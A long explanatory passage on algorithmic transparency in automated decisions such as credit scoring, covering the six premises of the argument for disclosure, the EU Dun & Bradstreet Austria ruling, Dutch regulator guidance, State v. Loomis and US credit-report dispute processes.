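# Algorithmic transparency as a means of checking data and overriding decisions, and its limits

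## The argument and the parts of an algorithmic decision

Algorithmic transparency is the disclosure of information about decisions that computers make, or help to make, about people. Lenders use computers this way to grant or refuse credit, welfare agencies to set benefits, employers to sort job applications, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The technology ranges from a simple points table to a language model that reads a file and drafts a recommendation. An *algorithmic decision* is one that a computed rule or model makes or substantially shapes. The *affected person* is the person the decision is about. A *reviewer* is a human who examines the algorithm's output, before or after it takes effect, and may depart from it.

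*Fair, Transparent, and Accountable Algorithmic Decision-making Processes* (Lepri, Oliver and colleagues, 2018) describes transparency as openness about both the data and the mechanisms of a model. An organisation can disclose that it uses an algorithm, what data the algorithm used, what rule it applied, and why it produced a particular result. Organisations often disclose one of these without the others.

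A common practical argument for disclosure is that people who can see the data and the rule can find mistakes and get bad outcomes reversed, so open decisions end up better than secret ones. This argument rests on at least six separate claims, most of which concern people and offices more than computers.

### A loan application in five parts

Most algorithmic decisions break down into input data, a rule or model, a score, a threshold and an action. An invented lender shows how they fit together. It records three facts about each applicant and computes:

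score = 20 + income in thousands of euros − 10 × missed payments + years at current address

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 60. One applicant earns 42,000 euros a year, has one missed payment on file and has lived at her address for three years. Her score is 20 + 42 − 10 + 3 = 55, so the lender refuses the loan.

The three recorded facts are the input data, the formula is the rule, 55 is the score, 60 is the threshold and the refusal is the action. The threshold is listed separately because setting it takes a different kind of judgement. Lowering it to 55 would approve this applicant along with some others who will not repay, while raising it would turn away more people who would have repaid. Diakopoulos points out in *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that designers can tune a classifier to make fewer mistakes of one type only by accepting more of the other,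 and that choosing the balance is a value judgement.

The lender cares about whether the applicant will repay. Each input is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for repayment.

Anyone can redo the sum with a formula this short. One can also trace each step of a small decision tree from income and credit history to the verdict, as Tech Policy Press explains in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR*. Nobody can trace a large language model's steps this way, so organisations use *post-hoc explanations*, which are accounts of an output produced afterwards by a separate method or by the model itself. The five parts are also not always distinct, since a language model can read a file and recommend refusal without producing a score or threshold. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) still treats predictive,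 generative and agentic systems together, because a decision-maker can use secrecy to avoid answering for its choices in all three.

### Three ways for the refusal to be wrong

The applicant may never have missed a payment. Perhaps a clerk recorded an on-time payment as late, or somebody else's arrears ended up in her file. With zero missed payments, she scores 65 and should get the loan. The formula and the arithmetic are correct, but the lender applied them to a false fact.

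A misapplied rule is harder to spot from outside. Say the missed payment is real, but the software counts it twice, once from the lender's own ledger and once from a credit bureau's copy. The applicant now gets 45 where the stated rule gives 55. The lender refuses her either way, so for her the bug changes nothing. It does change things for a second applicant, who earns 52,000 euros and otherwise has the same record. The stated rule gives him 65 and a loan, and the software gives him 55 and a refusal. (A refusal letter that shows only "55" is therefore compatible with a correct decision, a false entry and a bug.)

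In the remaining case, the applicant did miss the payment, the software counted it once, and 55 is the right score. But she missed it because she was in hospital. If missed payments matter because they suggest that someone is careless with debts, this one is weak evidence of that, and a sensible loan officer might approve her anyway.

The false entry and the double count call for *verification*, which means checking that the data are true and that the stated rule, applied to them, gives the stated result. Two competent checkers with the same documents should agree. They may well disagree about the hospital stay, which calls for discretion, because they must judge it by the rule's purpose, and people interpret purposes differently. A sceptical loan officer could reply that a long illness cuts earnings and makes default more likely, whatever it reveals about character. If the lender added a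 clause exempting payments missed during a hospital stay, the same case would call for verification instead, with a hospital letter as the evidence.

Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes what happens when nobody can tell whether a decision rests on a false fact or a faulty rule. In September 2004, Colorado launched a computer system for Medicaid, food stamps and welfare, which issued hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions. Programmers had altered more than nine hundred rules while turning them into code. The food-stamp error rate rose from about 2.9 percent before the launch to 7.4 percent in 2005, when the national rate was about 5.5 percent. Citron imagines a sixty-year-old woman who loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's and then lives on the street. Federal law counts people as homeless while they stay temporarily in someone else's home, for up to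 ninety days, and homelessness can raise the food-stamp allotment. Yet the system does not class her as homeless. She cannot find out whether a caseworker recorded the stay with her sister wrongly or the code excludes anyone who has stayed with relatives.

Under American law, a wrong fact about one person calls for a hearing, while a new rule that affects thousands calls for public comment before it takes effect. An affected person who cannot tell whether a fact or the rule is at fault does not know which procedure to ask for.

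### What each disclosure opens, and to whom

The four kinds of transparency cover different parts of the decision, and different people can use them: the affected person, the reviewer, the *auditor* (who examines many decisions at once), and the general public, including journalists and researchers.

| What the lender discloses | Part of the decision it reveals | Who can use it | Fault it can bring to light in the loan case |
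|---|---|---|---|
| That it uses an algorithm | The existence of a computed step, and none of its content | Affected person, public | None directly |
| The data | The inputs | Affected person and reviewer, for one file; auditor, for many | The false missed payment |
| The rule | The formula and the threshold | Auditor, public; the affected person, if she also has her data | With the data and score, the double count |
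| The reasons for one result | The score and the factors behind it | Affected person, reviewer | The false payment; the double count, if the reasons include points; a prompt to mention the hospital |

The other rows depend on the first. Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes*, note that people who do not know that an algorithm took part in a decision can contest neither its use nor its workings. In 2016, France created a legal right of access to the rules behind administrative algorithms. The Senate added a duty to mention the algorithm on the decision itself, over the government's objection, because senators feared the right would otherwise stay "virtual".

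Disclosing the data helps the affected person most, because she knows whether she paid. A reviewer who sees "missed payments: 1" in the same file has no reason to doubt it. Disclosing the rule mostly helps auditors, who can recompute every score in a thousand files and find the ones that do not match, whereas few applicants will read a lender's code. The public has no need to see anyone's payment history, but it may want to know how often the lender wrongly refuses people. Diakopoulos compares publishing that error rate to car makers publishing crash-test results without disclosing how they engineered the car.

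Cofone and Strandburg base a regulatory proposal on these differences. They argue that the law should tailor disclosure to each audience instead of treating it as all or nothing, because affected people, the public at large and commercial competitors want different information and would use it in different ways, some of them harmful. Diakopoulos sorts what an organisation could disclose into five categories: the human involvement, the data, the model, the inferences with their error rates, and the presence of an algorithm. The table has no row for human involvement, which includes who on the lender's staff chose the weights and who is responsible for them. That information becomes important once somebody wants the weights changed.

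Most affected people receive disclosure in the form of reasons, which can contain very little information. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that the lender refused her for "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". She now knows why she was refused, but she cannot check whether the lender assessed her history accurately, find out whether a different figure would have changed the answer, or compare herself with similar applicants. Stewart calls this the difference between explanation, which answers "why this decision?", and contestation (formally challenging a decision), which answers "was it correct?". Even good reasons can be useful for something other than checking the decision. The applicant who sees the whole sum learns that an income of 47,000 euros would have brought her to 60, which helps with her next application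 but does not show whether this refusal was a mistake.

### The argument, premise by premise

The practical argument is that disclosure leads to better decisions. Its last step is usually an *override*, in which a human replaces the algorithm's output with a different decision. Each premise below is paired with a way it could fail in the loan applicant's case.

1. **The disclosure is sufficient.** It contains what a checker needs to find the fault. A letter that mentions "credit history" and leaves out the missed payment fails here.
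2. **The data can be corrected.** Someone can establish the truth and get the record changed. The applicant may have no receipt, or the credit bureau may stand by its entry.
3. **The stated reasons are true, and they bear on whether the decision is right.** The letter might blame her short time at the address when the missed payment made the difference. Or it might name the payment truthfully and leave open whether the payment should count against her.
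4. **A human notices the fault.** The double count is there to find, and the loan officer, with fifty files to clear before lunch, reads "55, refuse" and moves on.
5. **Someone has the power and a reason to act.** The officer notices but cannot change the outcome in the software, or expects the blame if the loan later goes bad.
6. **The override improves matters.** The officer who approves the hospital patient also approves people with a good story and no means to repay.

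The conclusion depends on all six premises. A single case may not test every one. The double count, for instance, leaves the applicant's record untouched, so it doesn't test premise 2. As a general claim about transparency, though, the argument fails if any premise is generally false, and it weakens quickly if each is only mostly true. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred refusals rest on false data and that 80 percent of the cases reaching each step get past it. After six steps, only 26 of the hundred end in a correct approval. Overrides can also spoil sound decisions, and any such losses must be subtracted from the 26. The doubt about premise 6 is serious. *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, an essay in the magazine Psyche, grants that humans can respond to new arguments and information in ways that a mechanical process cannot, but still holds that human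 review of even a simple algorithmic tool tends to add mistakes.

Stewart describes a similar chain for formal challenges, in which failure at any of five stages blocks the challenge. The affected person may get no reason for the decision, get a reason without the evidence to test it, have evidence but no forum to bring it to, find a forum with no standards for success, or win without anyone correcting anything. The list covers much of premises 1, 2 and 5, but is less helpful on whether a human looking at the evidence will see the fault and whether the new decision will be better than the old one.

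Stewart also coded 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions, from 2012 to 2025. Among those that had reached an outcome, challengers with no access to evidence about the system won 1 of 11, and challengers with at least partial access won 101 of 109. This gap does not measure the effect of disclosure. Stewart says it is almost certainly due to selection, and eleven cases are very few. The coding also tended to put stronger cases in the access group, because a borderline case counted as "partial access" if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system. Six disputes with online platforms are more informative, though they are also few. The first premise held in these disputes, since the challengers had full access to the evidence. The fifth premise failed, and they lost every time, because Section 230, a US statute that shields platforms from liability,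 barred their claims.

### Where the idea comes from

The legal version of the argument is older than most of the technology. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state could cut off someone's welfare payments. In a passage Citron quotes, the Court reasoned that clear notice makes an agency less likely to act on false facts or misapplied rules, which are the two faults that verification can catch.

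Three years later an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), chaired by the computer scientist Willis Ware, applied similar thinking to computer files in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973). The committee worried that it was becoming easier for record-keeping systems to affect people and harder for people to affect the systems. It proposed a code based on five principles. No record system should be secret; people should be able to find out what is in their record and how an organisation uses it, stop its use for a new purpose without their consent, and correct it; and the organisation should make sure the data are reliable enough for their intended use. Under the detailed safeguards, people could contest whether their data were accurate, complete, pertinent and necessary to keep. If the organisation refused a correction, it had to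 note the person's objection and pass it on with the disputed data.

In the loan case, HEW's safeguards would deal with the false payment, and a challenge on completeness might get the hospital stay added to the file. The safeguards would do little about the double count, because they gave people a right to their data and to know how it was used, but no right to the formula.

France took that further step in its data law of 1978. In the final text, which the Sénat adopted in December 1977, Article 3 gave every person the right to know and contest the information and reasoning in any automated processing whose results were used against them. Article 2 barred administrations and private bodies from judging a person's behaviour solely on an automated profile, and barred courts from basing such a judgement on one at all. Article 36 let people demand the correction of data that were inaccurate,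 incomplete, ambiguous or out of date. In a dispute, the organisation bore the burden of proof unless the person had supplied the data or agreed to their supply. Under that rule, the lender would have to show that the applicant missed the payment.

According to Ducros and colleagues, however, Article 3 fell into near-disuse around 1990, and the French data protection authority played a major part in that. In 2023 the research group tested the rights that exist today on fourteen algorithms in public and private use. Six requests received a substantive reply, and one led the public employment service to disclose the source code that ranks jobseekers' emails. Fourteen requests are too few to generalise from, but they suggest that a right on paper is not enough to establish the first premise.

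In the United States, Citron (2008) brought the question back to rules, arguing that programmers make policy when they write code and that citizens can neither see nor debate the result. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, extended the argument to private scoring systems. They proposed that regulators should be able to test these systems for fairness and accuracy, and that individuals should get a meaningful chance to challenge scores that misclassify them. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, focused on the challenge itself. They observed that American proposals concentrated on system-wide measures such as audits, and argued for adding an individual right to contest, modelled on due process. European data protection law already contains such a right, alongside a disputed right to an explanation. Kaminski and Urban treat transparency as a precondition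 for contesting, since people cannot meaningfully challenge a decision whose data and reasoning they cannot see.

### Reasons as something owed

Some writers value explanations even when they lead to no corrections. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), distinguish three reasons for wanting an explanation: it can help people act, it can allow a decision to be evaluated, and it can be good in itself, because an institution that judges a person without giving reasons slights her dignity and autonomy. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) links the ability to challenge a decision to dignity and autonomy as well. Stewart, too, bases the normative case on procedural fairness, arguing that people deserve the opportunity to present evidence, whatever effect this has on the success rate.

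Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) is harder to classify because its argument overlaps only partly with the practical one. She grounds the right in an interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to plan around an institution's rules and to press one's own case when its decisions go badly. Self-advocacy includes getting errors fixed, but her argument also covers an applicant whom the lender treated correctly and who wants to understand the rules that apply to her.

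If a lender never made errors, the practical argument would give it no reason to disclose, because there would be no errors to find. The argument from respect would still apply in full. Evidence that reviewers rarely notice errors, or that their overrides do more harm than good, would also weaken the practical argument without affecting the argument from respect.

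## What must be disclosed before a decision can be checked

The first premise of the practical argument is that a disclosure contains what a checker needs to find the fault. The leading European ruling on how much must be disclosed is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, a mobile phone operator refused a contract worth 10 euros a month to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy.

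CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Its Article 15 gives people a right to see the data an organisation holds on them. At least where a computer alone makes a decision with serious effects, they also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet had the same duties even though it had only supplied a score and the operator had turned CK away. The Court had held in December 2023, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it.

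The firm sent CK a score that indicated very good credit and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the refusal was based on a profile that rated her unable to pay 10 euros a month. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that the firm had explained too little. That decision became final, but the firm sent nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, considered that the firm had done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court needed to determine what information the firm had to give her.

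CK could tell that something was wrong only because her good score was inconsistent with the refusal. If the firm had sent her a poor score with an invented account of how it arose, the score would have fit the refusal and she would have had no grounds for suspicion. The Vienna court worried more generally that if people cannot check what an organisation tells them, it can tell them anything, and the right of access becomes worthless.

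### What the expert asked for

The Vienna court appointed an expert to list the minimum information that CK needed. The fullest account of the list comes from Richard de la Tour (2024) in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. He was the Advocate General in the case, a member of the Court of Justice who proposes a ruling before the judges decide. The list has five main items, each of which reveals a different part of the calculation.

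- **Her own data**, such as her date of birth, address and sex. CK knows these facts better than anyone, so she can spot a false entry.
- **The formula.** It shows which data count and how they combine, and it lets her redo the sum.
- **The value the firm gave her on each factor.** An address is not a number, and the firm has to turn it into one before the formula can use it. The data may be right and the formula right while this conversion goes wrong.
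- **The intervals within which different data get the same value.** These show whether the firm put her in the correct band.
- **Other people's scores under the same rule.** These let her test whether the formula she received is the one the firm uses.

To see why the intervals matter, suppose the invented lender from the previous section replaces "years at current address" with bands: no points for less than two years, 3 points for two to five years, and 8 points for more than five. The applicant's file shows 3 points, so her score is still 55 and the arithmetic is correct. But she has lived there for five years and two months, and the software has rounded that down to five. She should have received 8 points, which would have given her a score of 60 and the loan. Even if she could see her data, the formula and the value "3", she could not tell that 3 was wrong unless she also knew where the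 band ends.

The comparison scores are the least obvious item. One score is weak evidence for a formula, because many formulas produce the same number. Suppose the lender wants to hide that its original rule counts missed payments. It could tell the applicant that her score is 13 plus her income in thousands of euros, which gives the correct 55 (13 + 42). The second applicant, who earned 52,000 euros and had the same record otherwise, gets 65 under both formulas, so his score wouldn't show that the lender's explanation is false. The score of someone with a different payment history would. An applicant with an income of 42,000 euros, three years at the address and no missed payments scores 65 under the real rule and 55 under the false one.

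The expert wanted at least 25 comparable cases from around the same time, with names attached. A made-up formula of the lender's type has four adjustable numbers, the constant and three weights. A firm could tune these to fit four varied cases but would be very unlikely to make them fit 25. A more elaborate fake, with bands, would have more numbers to tune. The names presumably matter because a firm could invent anonymous cases as easily as it could invent a formula. Disclosing them also causes a legal problem, since the people named have data protection rights too.

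Even with everything on the list, CK could establish that the firm applied its rule correctly to true data and still not know whether a person's address helps predict whether they will pay their phone bill. Checking that requires figures on how often the scores are wrong, which concern the rule rather than her case.

### What the Court granted

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian decision that CK was trying to enforce. It held that the main purpose of access to the logic of a fully automated decision is to let people state their view of the decision and contest it, and that they cannot fully use those rights without first understanding the reasons. It therefore recognised the disputed right to an explanation, which requires the organisation to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the particular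 result.

The Court also required the explanation to be concise and intelligible, and to let the person understand which of her data the organisation used. Complexity does not excuse the organisation from explaining. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the duty by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The expert's formula was therefore not a sufficient answer, though it could form part of one.

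The Court told the Vienna judges to distinguish between two possible reasons for the contradictory score. If the firm had never given CK the profile it made for the phone operator, she could get it under her ordinary right to see her data. If the firm had produced two different results about her, it owed her an explanation of the difference.

The Court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result. A *counterfactual explanation* like this states which changes in the data would have changed the decision. It is short and easy to understand, and it can reveal some faults. If the lender writes that it would have approved the applicant had she not missed a payment, and she never missed one, she knows what to dispute.

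It is much less useful for detecting a misapplied rule. Under the lender's stated formula, she would have needed an income of 47,000 euros. If the software counts her missed payment twice, she would have needed 57,000, and a letter generated by the same software would quote that figure. The letter would accurately describe what the software does, so she could recognise the mistake only if she had the formula to check the figure against.

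A counterfactual can sometimes show that a decision was wrong without disclosing the formula behind it. The Dutch data protection authority cites a Finnish example in draft guidance of April 2026, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026). A man asked why a lender had automatically rejected him, and discovered that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. He could object without seeing the calculation because the fault lay in what the rule took into account, which a one-sentence explanation revealed.

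### Following an explanation and recomputing a score

Richard de la Tour had asked for more than the Court later granted. In his view, the information had to be complete enough for CK to verify that it was accurate and that there was an objective and causal link between the firm's method and its result. He concluded in the same opinion that the firm need not disclose its algorithm, because people without technical training could not understand it.

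These two positions are hard to reconcile. The invented lender can satisfy both because its formula fits on one line, but a credit agency with several hundred inputs cannot, because an account short enough for CK to follow will leave out most of what she would need to recompute her score. Richard de la Tour says such an account should contain the method, the criteria and their weighting. If the weights are rounded or averaged over all customers, she can learn roughly what mattered but cannot reproduce her own result. He concedes that what the organisation discloses may not be enough for verification, and that disclosing more may harm other people's rights.

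The Court did not repeat the verification test, although the Vienna judges had asked about it directly. The words "actually applied" give CK no way to find out whether the firm described its procedure truthfully, though one could argue that they serve the same purpose as the test, since a firm that describes a procedure it did not use breaks the law. The Court did confirm that people can check whether their data are correct, under the separate right to see them. CK can therefore readily detect a false entry, but she may not be able to detect a misapplied rule.

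The fact that CK may not understand the formula is also a weaker reason for withholding it than it looks. The expert in Vienna could read it, and people routinely hand documents they do not understand to someone who does. An organisation can give the customer a plain account and give a complete one to whoever checks on her behalf. The Court objected only to the "mere communication" of a formula, and Richard de la Tour accepted that a firm may volunteer technical details as long as it adds an explanation. The ruling clearly entitles CK to the plain account, but it is much less clear whether she can insist on the complete one. The Court left it to the Vienna judges to apply its answer to her case.

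### From insightful models to opaque ones

Dutch courts had been fairly generous with such requests before the ruling. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) discusses three judgments from April 2023 in which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely granted requests by Uber and Ola drivers to learn how the companies' algorithms worked. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, later tried to turn the case law into practical instructions and published a 31-page draft for consultation in April 2026.

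The authority distinguishes a general explanation, which an organisation normally provides before it decides anything, from a specific one, which it gives to a person who asks about her own case. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what the specific explanation must include: the personal data used as factors, the weight of each factor in that decision, the steps the algorithm took, any intermediate scores or categories, and how the data relate to the outcome. This list is closer to the Vienna expert's than anything in the Court's judgment is, but it has no equivalent of the comparison cases. To keep the explanation readable, the authority recommends layering it, so that the person first gets a short overview and can click through to the details.

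How far this works depends on the model. According to PPC Land, the authority sorts models along a range from "insightful" to "opaque". At the insightful end are small decision trees, short lists of rules and simple formulas. The draft's example predicts house prices in Groningen:

price = 100,000 + 5,000 × floor area in square metres

Anyone can confirm that the model values a house of 80 square metres at 500,000 euros. The authority names three properties that make such a model easy to explain: equal changes in the input produce equal changes in the output, the direction of the effect never reverses, and few factors interact. A plain explanation of this model is also complete, so there is no conflict between making the result easy to follow and letting people recompute it.

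In the middle are large decision trees, formulas with many variables and some neural networks. For these the authority discusses counterfactuals and methods that estimate how much each factor contributed to one result, such as SHAP and LIME. It does not think they are enough. The draft cites an interdisciplinary study which concluded that none of the available techniques explains a decision completely enough for the affected person to check it, so organisations may have to add further information. (Whether the factors that such methods name are the ones that really produced the output is a separate problem, for which researchers have developed tests.)

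According to the authority, no technique yet explains the most opaque models well enough. Before deploying an opaque model, an organisation has to establish whether it can give the explanation it owes. If it can't, the implication is that it should choose another model or put a human in charge of the decision. This is a considerable demand, because an opaque model may predict better than an interpretable one, and the authority would have lenders and insurers give up some accuracy for the sake of explanations.

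The authority rules out relying on a language model's own explanation of its decision. In its example, a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and, when prompted for an explanation, adds that 3 times 3 is 9. This supports the answer but does not describe how the system arrived at it, and the authority argues that a model has no means of evaluating its own parameters or training. The gap hardly matters in arithmetic, where anyone can check the answer directly, but it does matter in credit decisions. If a model recommends refusal and gives "unstable employment" as the reason, the applicant can dispute whether her employment is unstable, but no one can look up whether she would have repaid. She needs to know whether her employment record really led to the refusal, and the model's own explanation is poor evidence of that.

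Elsewhere the draft shows that an explanation can be clear without being checkable. The authority rejects a letter telling an applicant that she scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1", and prefers one stating that the amount she asked to borrow had the greatest influence on the refusal. The second letter is better, but it still gives her no figure to verify, and the further layers would have to supply one.

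The authority announced in CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a notice for a conference workshop in May 2026, that it would publish its guidance later that year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) reports on the authority's inquiry into 29 debt collection agencies, some of which search the internet, public registers and social media for information about debtors and then calculate the chance of recovering the money. Some of the agencies' decisions were fully automated, and agencies often did not know which rules applied to them. The authority told the industry to explain its algorithms clearly to debtors and to map the personal data it processes, which an agency must do before it can disclose those data. The trade association replied that it could not judge whether the sample was typical of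 its members.

### Formulas that stay secret

Dun & Bradstreet said it disclosed so little because its algorithm was a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known or easily accessible in the trade, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A scoring formula can plausibly meet all three conditions, and the Austrian Supreme Court treats profiling algorithms as trade secrets. Austrian data protection law, as a rule, denied people access to their data if that access would compromise a trade secret.

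The Court of Justice rejected that general rule. A firm that believes the information contains a trade secret or other people's personal data must hand it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the affected person may see. The Dutch authority takes the same position in its draft, and adds that a general concern about business interests is not enough to justify limiting an explanation. An organisation that limits an explanation must tell the person that it has done so and why.

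This procedure shows the formula to someone who could check it, but does not clearly require anyone to do so. The Vienna judges had asked whether a court could verify the firm's information on CK's behalf if she was not allowed to see it. The Court answered that the judges must determine the extent of her access, and did not spell out a duty to rerun her score. They may well choose to rerun it, but how good that check is will depend on how well they combine the formula with facts that CK knows and they do not. In the example with the address bands, a judge who sees the secret intervals will find nothing wrong with 3 points for someone whose file lists five years at the address, unless that person is there to mention the extra two months.

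In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, European law lets judges restrict confidential documents to a small group that must include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers. A similar arrangement in credit cases would let an applicant's representative recompute her score without releasing the formula to competitors. But it would be expensive, and few people would go through it to dispute a decision about a phone contract.

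The Wisconsin Supreme Court dealt with secrecy very differently in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending from a person's criminal record and answers to a questionnaire. The scores marked him as high risk, and the judge cited them when sentencing him to six years in prison. The vendor, Northpointe, kept the tool's weights secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how it had calculated the scores. Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information.

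The court ruled against him. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. Judges could still consult COMPAS, as long as the score did not determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. Reports containing the scores also had to carry written warnings to judges, including that the vendor kept the weighting of factors secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had questioned whether it disproportionately rated minority offenders as high risk.

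Such warnings may persuade a judge to rely less on COMPAS in general, but they do not help identify which defendant's score is wrong, or whether it is too high or too low. The comparison with Austria is limited because the GDPR does not cover criminal sentencing, and because a judge, not the software, decided Loomis's prison term. Still, Loomis had only the first of the five items on the Vienna expert's list. This allowed him to check his questionnaire for wrong answers, but nobody in the courtroom could have detected a misapplied weight.

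## Finding and correcting errors in the data

Loomis would have benefited from finding a wrong answer in his questionnaire only if someone had then corrected it. The second premise of the practical argument is that people can get such errors corrected. American credit reporting is the longest-running test of this premise. Three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on about 200 million people and sell reports to lenders, landlords and employers. Since 1970, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) has given people the right to dispute information in their files.

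### From a refusal to a new score

Suppose the hypothetical loan applicant lives in the United States and the false missed payment came from a credit bureau's report. The lender has to send her an *adverse action notice* and tell her in it that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. She orders the report, finds the entry and writes to the bureau.

When a consumer disputes a payment on her credit report, the credit bureau must send the dispute and all relevant information within five business days to the *furnisher*, the bank or debt collector that reported the payment. The credit bureau normally has 30 days to complete a "reasonable reinvestigation" and five more business days to send her the result in writing. These deadlines appear in the *First Amended Complaint* (2025), a court filing by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer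 credit. The credit bureau must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or incomplete or cannot verify. The next lender to request a report will then compute her score from the corrected data.

The rule about unverifiable entries is generous in principle, since she does not have to prove that she paid. But correcting the file does not reopen her refused application. She has to apply again, and by then the flat she wanted to buy may no longer be available.

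### How many errors people find

The best evidence on how often this process changes anything comes from a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) describes the study's design and a follow-up a year later. Pilot studies had shown that people with low credit scores were less likely to volunteer and more likely to have errors in their files, so the researchers sent them proportionally more invitations and offered them $75 instead of $25.

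The 1,001 participants went through their three credit reports by phone with a trained associate. When a participant spotted a possible error that could affect her score, the associate drafted a dispute letter, and the participant signed it and posted it to the bureau as any other customer would. After at least eight weeks, the researchers pulled new reports, and FICO, the company whose scores most lenders use, recalculated the participants' scores.

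| Stage reached | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed at least one error that could affect the score | 262 | 26% |
| A bureau changed at least one report | 206 | 21% |
| The score changed | 129 | 13% |
| The score rose enough to reach a better risk tier | 52 | 5% |

Most of the corrections were small. Of the 129 people whose scores changed, more than half had a change of fewer than 20 points, and nine ended up with lower scores. About one participant in 250 had a change of more than 100 points, according to the FTC's announcement of the results. Still, 5 percent is a lot of people in a system that covers most American adults, and a better tier can mean a cheaper car loan.

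The study counted an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the report, so it relied on the dispute process to measure the errors that the process is supposed to catch. A bureau might delete a true entry because nobody confirmed it in time, or keep a false one because the furnisher insisted on it. The bureaus made no changes for 56 people and only some of the requested changes for another 109. Of 121 people interviewed about their unresolved disputes, 37 had come to accept that the bureau was right. The other 84 still thought their reports were wrong, and half of those planned to give up, most often because the item did not seem important enough to pursue. A year later, deleted items had reappeared in only 2 of 202 cases.

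The participants also had help from someone who knew credit reports, who read the file with them and wrote the letter. The 5 percent figure therefore shows how many people could benefit from a careful check, but far fewer will carry one out alone. Disputes mostly remove errors that hurt the person disputing, because an applicant whose file omits a real default has little reason to mention it. A lender that wants accurate data needs another way to find errors that favor its customers.

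Later counts are higher but less reliable. In a 2021 Consumer Reports analysis, 5,858 volunteers checked their files and just over a third found at least one error. People who already suspect a mistake are more likely to volunteer, and the magazine noted that its sample was not nationally representative.

### Disputes reduced to codes

Bureaus and furnishers handle most disputes through a web platform called e-OSCAR. The bureau fills in a one-page form with the customer's details, the disputed account and a three-digit code for the type of dispute, sometimes with a short description or attached documents. The furnisher returns the form, using a two-digit code to tell the bureau to keep, change or delete the entry. According to the CFPB, this exchange is typically the only communication between the two companies during a reinvestigation.

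The code used to pass on a dispute can leave out details needed to find the error. Suppose a bank agrees to accept $3,000 to settle a debt of $5,000, and the customer's file still shows the account as unpaid. The CFPB alleges that Experian's online form had no option for a settled account and told such customers to choose "Account paid in full". Experian then sent the furnisher code 106, a general dispute about the account's status or history, although a code for settlements existed and Experian's own staff used it for disputes by phone and post. A bank clerk who receives code 106 may correctly read in the ledger that $5,000 was due and $3,000 arrived, and confirm the entry without learning about the settlement.

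Even a perfect code would not help if the error began in the furnisher's own records. Comparing the bureau's copy with the bank's ledger finds copying mistakes, but if the bank recorded an on-time payment as late, both records will contain the same error. Finding it requires evidence from elsewhere, such as the customer's bank statement. By the end of 2013, the industry had upgraded e-OSCAR to forward customers' documents and require lenders to look at them. The CFPB alleges that Experian's staff sometimes failed to attach these documents, and that Experian accepted furnishers' answers even when the answers were improbable or it had reason to doubt the furnisher.

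Experian denies these allegations. A judge refused to dismiss the case in October 2025, and the CFPB's page on the lawsuit, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, lists the exchange of evidence as still under way. The National Consumer Law Center's *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026) makes the same complaint about all three bureaus, comparing them to "a judge who always rules for the defendant". The centre campaigns against the bureaus' practices, and "always" is too strong, because the FTC's figures show that four in five people who filed disputes got at least one change.

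Staffing helps explain why nobody looks closely at disputes. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million line items, ProPublica reported in March 2026. If those workers had handled every item by hand over 250 eight-hour days, they would have had about 32 seconds for each. TransUnion says it has since hired more people but won't say how many.

### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

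People who cannot resolve an error with a credit bureau can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint and requires a response. The CFPB received about 6.6 million complaints in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, and about 88 percent concerned credit or consumer reporting, according to the law firm Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026).

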